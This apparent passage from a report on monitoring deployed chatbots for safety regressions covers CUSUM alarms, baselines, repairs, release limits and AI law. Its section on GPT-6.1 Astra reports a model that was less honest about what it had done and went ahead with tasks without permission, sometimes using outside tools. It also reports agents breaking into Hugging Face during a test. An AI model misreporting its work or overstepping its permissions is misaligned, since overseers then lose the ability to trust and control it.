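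OpenAI's live data suggest that such background changes are large. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though new standing instructions may explain part of this. But in the quarter of cases with the largest variation, the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

A baseline from one or two weeks after release is therefore unreliable. Even in stable traffic, 10 failures in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the normal rate is 1.5% and the developer sets the chart to 1%, the average time to a false alarm falls from 38,000 cases to about 3,000, or 30 weeks. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) also found in simulations that a CUSUM reached its intended false-alarm rate only as the clean baseline sample grew. *The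 CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) designed a chart for newborns in poor condition, using four years of births as the baseline for the fifth.

Copying a threshold from another service is also risky. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM on synthetic patient data and found that its false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the group of simulated patients than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one group did not work reliably on another.

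Hospitals deal with changes in their patients by giving each one an individual expected risk. In the version that *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes, the score is

W = y ln Q − ln(1 − π + Qπ),

where y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, π is the expected risk, and Q is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect. With Q = 2, a bad answer adds 0.68 in a conversation where the expected failure rate is 1%, but only 0.51 where it is 20%. A developer could estimate π from the length, language and topic of each conversation. An influx of long, difficult conversations would then raise the expected number of failures along with the actual number.

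*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict loan defaults by tracking the calibration slope each month. It ignores changes in the overall default rate, so a recession that affects all borrowers alike does not set off the alarm. With a 5% error level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. This design would be wrong for crisis conversations, where the developer needs to detect a general rise in bad answers.

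The developer can also replay each week's sampled openings with both the old and new models, so that a difficult December affects both. As in McNemar's test, only two kinds of cases count: new failures, where only the new model fails, and fixes, where only the old one does. These are equally common when the two models have the same failure rate. If the new model's failure rate is twice the old one's and their failures are unrelated, two thirds of these cases are new failures. Each new failure then adds ln[(2/3)/(1/2)] = 0.29 to the chart's running total, and each fix subtracts 0.41. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, this chart needs more than twice as many cases as the ordinary one, and reviewers have to grade two answers for each.

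### A new baseline with each release

If a developer starts a new test for each of ten releases, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten releases brings the overall chance back down to about 5%, but it raises the gambler's target from 20 dollars to 200. Detecting a doubling then takes about 1,400 cases instead of 830.

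*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) runs a single betting process through every change of model. The system answers each question with a set of possible answers, and a failure is a set that omits the right one. The operator must choose a new model before collecting fresh test questions for it. They then use those questions to set the size of the answer sets and to calculate an upper limit on the new model's failure rate, which Dubey and Huo call its allowance. Each bet is that the failure rate exceeds the allowance, and the accumulated wealth carries over when the model changes. All the allowances, including any the operator calculates and then discards, share one error budget.

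In simulations with a 5% total budget, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. When the operator switched to a weaker model, using fresh test questions kept the failure rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target. The failure rate was 15.4% when the operator reused the old model's settings.

With only 100 test questions, however, the allowance was 17.5% for a target of 10%, so the failure rate could rise well above the target without setting off the alarm. An ordinary chatbot also cannot compensate for a weaker model by giving a larger set of answers. If its developer measured a new normal rate after every release, a version that failed twice as often would double that rate. The normal rate should therefore come from the same fixed early version that the developer uses to prevent small losses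 from accumulating.

### Many slices, few reviewers

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used CUSUM charts to track how often two commercial AI products reported each kind of abnormality on 898 chest X-rays. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set each chart's threshold for a false-alarm risk of about 5%, and got four signals. At that rate, 80 charts would produce about four false alarms on average. They acknowledge that some of their signals may be false because they did not correct for the number of charts. They could not draw these charts for a second hospital group because its raw monitoring data had expired after 30 days, so an alarm meant to run for months needs its records kept for at least that many months.

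Suppose a developer runs 20 charts with a threshold of 4.6 and reviews 100 cases a week for each. Each chart averages one false alarm every seven years, so the full set averages one about every 19 weeks. Raising the threshold to about 7.6 restores the seven-year average for the whole set, but lengthens the detection delay from 1,000 to about 1,750 cases. Dolin and colleagues suggest using versions of false-discovery control designed for continuous monitoring.

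Reviewers' time is easier to reallocate. Suppose a team can grade 400 answers a week across eight slices. At 50 answers per slice, detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1% takes about 20 weeks. If the team instead grades 125 from each of the two most dangerous slices and 25 from each of the others, the delay falls to eight weeks for those two and rises to 40 weeks for the rest. If reviewers pick the riskiest-looking conversations within a slice, the normal failure rate has to be measured on conversations picked the same way.

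With a fixed number of reviews, a developer can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms. More reviews can shorten it without making false alarms more frequent, provided the developer also raises the threshold. At 500 reviews a week, a chart with a threshold of 4.6 detects a doubling in two weeks instead of ten, but its average of one false alarm per 38,000 cases then means one about every 18 months. Raising the threshold to 6.0 lengthens that interval to about six years and keeps the delay under three weeks. If the service receives 50,000 crisis messages a week, a doubling from 1% to 2% causes 500 extra bad answers a week, so cutting the delay from ten weeks to three would prevent about 3,500 bad answers.

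## Deciding what to do after a warning

An alarm shows only that a count has crossed a threshold. The developer still has to find out whether the model has got worse, what caused it and how much harm it does. This can take weeks, during which people in crisis may keep getting bad answers. If the old version still runs, the developer can send crisis conversations back to it on the first day and investigate afterwards. Switching back does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

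### Finding the cause

The cases that set off an alarm make the problem look worse than it is, because alarms tend to go off during runs of bad luck. The developer should therefore grade new cases instead, for example 1,000 answers to confirmed crisis messages. The chance of finding 15 or more bad answers is about 8% if the failure rate is still the normal 1%, and about 90% if it has doubled to 2%.

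The warning may also come from a fault in the grader. Regrading answers stored before the warning shows whether the grader has changed. An unchanged grader can still misjudge a new style of answer, so clinicians should judge a shuffled mix of old and new answers without knowing which model version wrote each one.

Next, the developer replays this week's openings with both versions. If both fail 2% of the time, the update is not to blame.

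If the new version fails more often but the old one does not, the developer has to work out which part of the update caused the increase. A release may combine new parameters, new standing instructions and a different reasoning setting. The developer can revert one component at a time and rerun the cases. The invented failure rates below show why these tests should start from the complete new release.

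| | Old instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old parameters | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| New parameters | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Restoring either the old instructions or the old parameters removes most of the loss. Someone who started from the old release and added one change at a time would have concluded that both were harmless. Two changes can also each cause the same failure on their own, in which case the developer has to remove both.

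When engineers have made many changes in sequence, they can find a faulty one by testing the version from halfway through, then repeating this on the half that contains the fault. This finds one faulty change among 16 in four rounds, but it can mislead if several changes interact. Causes within training are harder to isolate because engineers can't remove the effect of one batch of examples from a finished model. They can still test copies saved during training to see when the model got worse.

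To estimate the harm, the developer multiplies the number of crisis messages by the increase in the failure rate. Clinicians then read a sample of the new failures to judge how dangerous they are, since leaving out a crisis line is much less serious than naming a lethal dose.

### The smallest sufficient repair

Statisticians who maintain clinical models prefer the smallest change that fixes the problem. A hospital can leave a model alone, adjust its intercept, adjust both its intercept and slope, or refit it by re-estimating every coefficient. Refitting can correct the most errors, but with few patients it also fits the model to peculiarities of those patients.

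Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models*, proposed a way to choose. It compares the refitted model with each simpler option using

2 × (ln L_refit − ln L_simple),

where L is the probability that a model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. A large value means that refitting describes the new patients much better than the simpler option, after allowing for the extra coefficients.

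The hospital compares the refitted model with the original. If refitting is not significantly better, the hospital keeps the original. Otherwise it compares the refitted model with two simpler updates of the original, first one with only a new intercept and then one with a new intercept and slope. It adopts the first update that refitting does not significantly beat, and adopts the refitted model only if refitting beats both. This order keeps the chance of a needless update close to the chosen 5%, though slightly above it in small samples.

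One example was a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless enough to leave untreated. Such cancers made up 20% of cases in the data used to develop the model and 49% among 278 men in a screening programme. Refitting the model gave a significantly better fit than the original (p < 0.001) but not than changing only the intercept (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. A refit would have made the predictions too extreme, with an expected calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients.

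The procedure did less well when Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel applied it in 24 consecutive quarters to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant (*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, 2021). The table shows how often the procedure chose each option, depending on how many quarters of data it used.

| Choice | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
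| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| New intercept | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The published counts in the last column add up to 22 instead of 24.

With one quarter of data, the procedure left the model worse in some respects than not updating it. The c-statistic was 0.575, compared with 0.603 without updating, and the calibration slope was 0.12, compared with 0.79. Adjusting the intercept every quarter gave 0.605 and 0.76. Each refit had to estimate 15 numbers from a quarter with only about 60 deaths. More data helped, but the procedure never did better than simple recalibration.

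In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) studied a score that identifies American school students who report a suicide attempt. They froze the score in 2015 and tried to repair it for each of four later surveys. With 250 newly labelled students, of whom typically 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, changing only the intercept worked better than refitting the whole score in all 50 repetitions for every survey. In 2021 the score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added noise. In simulations, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* likewise found worse calibration after updates when the event rate had not changed.

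To justify a refit, the hospital therefore needs both a significant test result and enough events to estimate the new coefficients. Ma and colleagues also recommend a second reserved sample to check the result.

### Repairing a language model

The closest equivalent of a new intercept is a new threshold for the classifier that moves crisis conversations to a safer model. This changes one number and doesn't affect how the classifier ranks messages. Larger repairs include rewriting the standing instructions, training the model further on crisis examples, and repeating a whole stage of training.

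In a language model, however, a small edit can have wide effects. One new line of instructions applies to every conversation, as Anthropic found with its word limits, whereas a new intercept in a clinical model cannot change the order in which the model ranks patients. It therefore makes more sense to rank repairs by how many answers they change outside the affected slice.

The likelihood test compares simpler and more complex versions of one formula, so it does not apply to these repairs. A developer can still try the repairs in order and keep the first that brings the slice back within its margin without pushing another slice beyond its own. Each additional attempt makes it more likely that a repair passes by luck, so the final check should use the sealed test set.

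After a repair, developers need to recheck the other slices because repairs often cause damage elsewhere. Guan and colleagues warn that updating a medical model can make it less accurate on rare conditions or particular groups of patients. Added safeguards have side effects too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's protections against hacking may interrupt legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the flagged action, but the task stops for API customers. After repairing how a model responds to messages about self-harm, a developer should therefore test it on nurses' questions about overdoses, novelists' scenes and messages from bereaved relatives, as well as on slices that seem unrelated.

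### Four ways to respond

Rolling back to the old version is usually the fastest remedy, but it also brings back every fault the update fixed. The developer needs to have kept the old parameters, instructions, tools and serving software together, and to have tested that they still run. If an agent has memory, notes written under the new version can keep causing problems after a rollback unless the developer removes them or restores an earlier copy of the memory.

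An added safeguard can preserve the update's benefits, but it protects only the conversations it detects. Companies that use the model through the API may not get it. Retraining can address the cause and reach all users, but it takes longer and produces a new candidate model that needs the full set of tests.

The developer can also release the model and disclose that it got worse, as OpenAI did with the self-harm regression of August 2026. The disclosure should include the old and new failure rates, the number of cases tested and the largest decline that the data cannot rule out.

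### Setting limits before the results

A team that has worked on a model for months will find reasons to dismiss a bad result. It may say that the grader is too strict, the cases are unrealistic or the decline is statistically insignificant. Each explanation is sometimes true, which makes it hard to reject. Setting non-inferiority margins before the test leaves less room for these explanations, and the margins can be tighter where a bad answer does more harm. In the example below, the two versions of the model disagree on 2% of cases and are equally good.

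| Possible result of a bad answer | Margin (points) | Cases for an 80% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Serious but treatable harm | 1 | 1,600 |
| Inconvenience | 2 | 400 |

Ma and colleagues likewise advise setting the acceptable error in advance, based on what people will do with the score. They add that a statistical alarm should prompt a review and should not be the only basis for a deployment decision.

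However, strict limits on every rare category can block harmless updates. Suppose a developer tests 20 categories, and a new model that is as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the new model has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 90% would require about 2.6 times as many cases in each category. A developer that cannot collect them would block harmless updates, as well as some that help far more people than they hurt.

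An expected-harm calculation makes this trade-off explicit:

change in harm = Σ Nₖ × (new failure rate − old failure rate) × hₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of messages of kind k and hₖ is the chance that a bad answer leads to serious harm. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a week, including 500,000 from people in crisis and 2 million about medical emergencies. An update raises the failure rate for crisis messages from 1% to 1.5% and lowers it for medical emergencies from 3% to 2.5%. All the figures, including the chances of harm, are invented.

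| Kind of message | Change in bad answers per week | Chance of serious harm | Change in serious harms per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis | +2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | +2.5 |
| Medical emergency | −10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | −2.0 |

The update causes 0.5 more serious harms per week than it prevents. If the chance of harm in a crisis is 1 in 2,000 instead, the update prevents 0.75 more per week than it causes. Nobody knows these chances precisely, so a team that wants to release can easily choose values that support its case. The calculation also counts a benefit to one group as cancelling harm to another, which many people would reject.

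A better option may be to release the update but send crisis messages to the old version. If the classifier catches 90% of them, the extra harm falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and nearly all the medical benefit remains. A fixed limit therefore works best if it blocks only the unchanged update and still allows routing or other fixes. It makes sense to reserve such limits for a few slices where people could die, and to weigh expected harm for the rest. Any exception should require written reasons from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

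### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed by being less honest about what it had and had not done, and by going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

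Greater persistence may have caused both the gain and one of the losses. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) cites Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. If persistence makes a model finish more tasks but also ignore more limits, the developer cannot easily stop it from ignoring limits without also making it finish fewer tasks.

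The case shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a more capable model because of specific regressions. These accounts do not give the size of either regression or the limits that OpenAI applied, so it is unclear whether OpenAI set those limits in advance. Both regressions concern how agents carry out tasks, so they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a release over a rare category such as self-harm, and in August it had not done so. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a decline in candour about obstacles.

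A developer can also stop a model's training or internal use before release. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

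### Gradual release and a held-back group

A gradual release limits the damage from a regression that earlier tests missed. In the service with 500,000 crisis messages a week, giving the new version to 1% of users sends it about 5,000 of those messages. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, this causes about 50 extra bad answers a week, compared with 5,000 in a full release. Detection need not be slower if the team can review only 500 answers a week, because the smaller release already produces more than that.

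A small service gains much less from a 1% release. If it handles a million messages a week, the release would include about five crisis messages a week, and collecting 1,000 would take nearly four years. Its developer has to rely on replay and written test cases, or start with a larger share of users.

The choice of early users also matters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners before others. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. This can limit misuse, but security companies' use of a model is unlikely to show how it treats a suicidal teenager. To learn that, the developer needs to give access to a random share of ordinary users.

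After the full release, the developer can keep a random 1% to 5% of users on the old version for several months. Each person should stay in the same group throughout. As in a shorter live experiment, if failures rise only among users of the new version, the update is probably the cause. The comparison can also reveal slow harms, such as emotional dependence, that a two-week experiment would miss.

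If the new version is safer, users held back on the old one keep getting worse answers. The developer should therefore set an end date for the holdback and a rule for stopping it early. Once a safety improvement is clear, the developer can move everyone to the new version and continue the comparison by replay.

### Legal duties

Most law on monitoring AI after release depends on what a company intends its system to do. In the United States, the maker of an AI-based medical device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists future changes, explains how the maker will test them and assesses their risks. After approval, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans are voluntary, but they are the closest legal equivalent to setting release limits in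 advance.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed that December. The request created no duties, though device makers already have to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. None of this normally applies to a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosing or treating disease, but a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be a medical device.

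Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and many medical devices. The Act originally applied this duty to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for regulated products. Providers therefore need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them. An ordinary chatbot falls outside Article 72 unless someone offers it for a high-risk use.

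Other parts of the Act can apply to the model behind a chatbot. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, which can include a person's death. These duties do not require developers to compare every update with its predecessor on crisis conversations.

OpenAI has a framework for meeting the European code of practice and California's frontier AI law. It defines systemic risk as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A regression that harms people one at a time, in separate conversations, would probably not meet that definition.

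California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. It may cover general-purpose chatbots, because it defines a companion chatbot partly by whether the system can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could stay the same even if the chatbot's answers around those referrals got worse.
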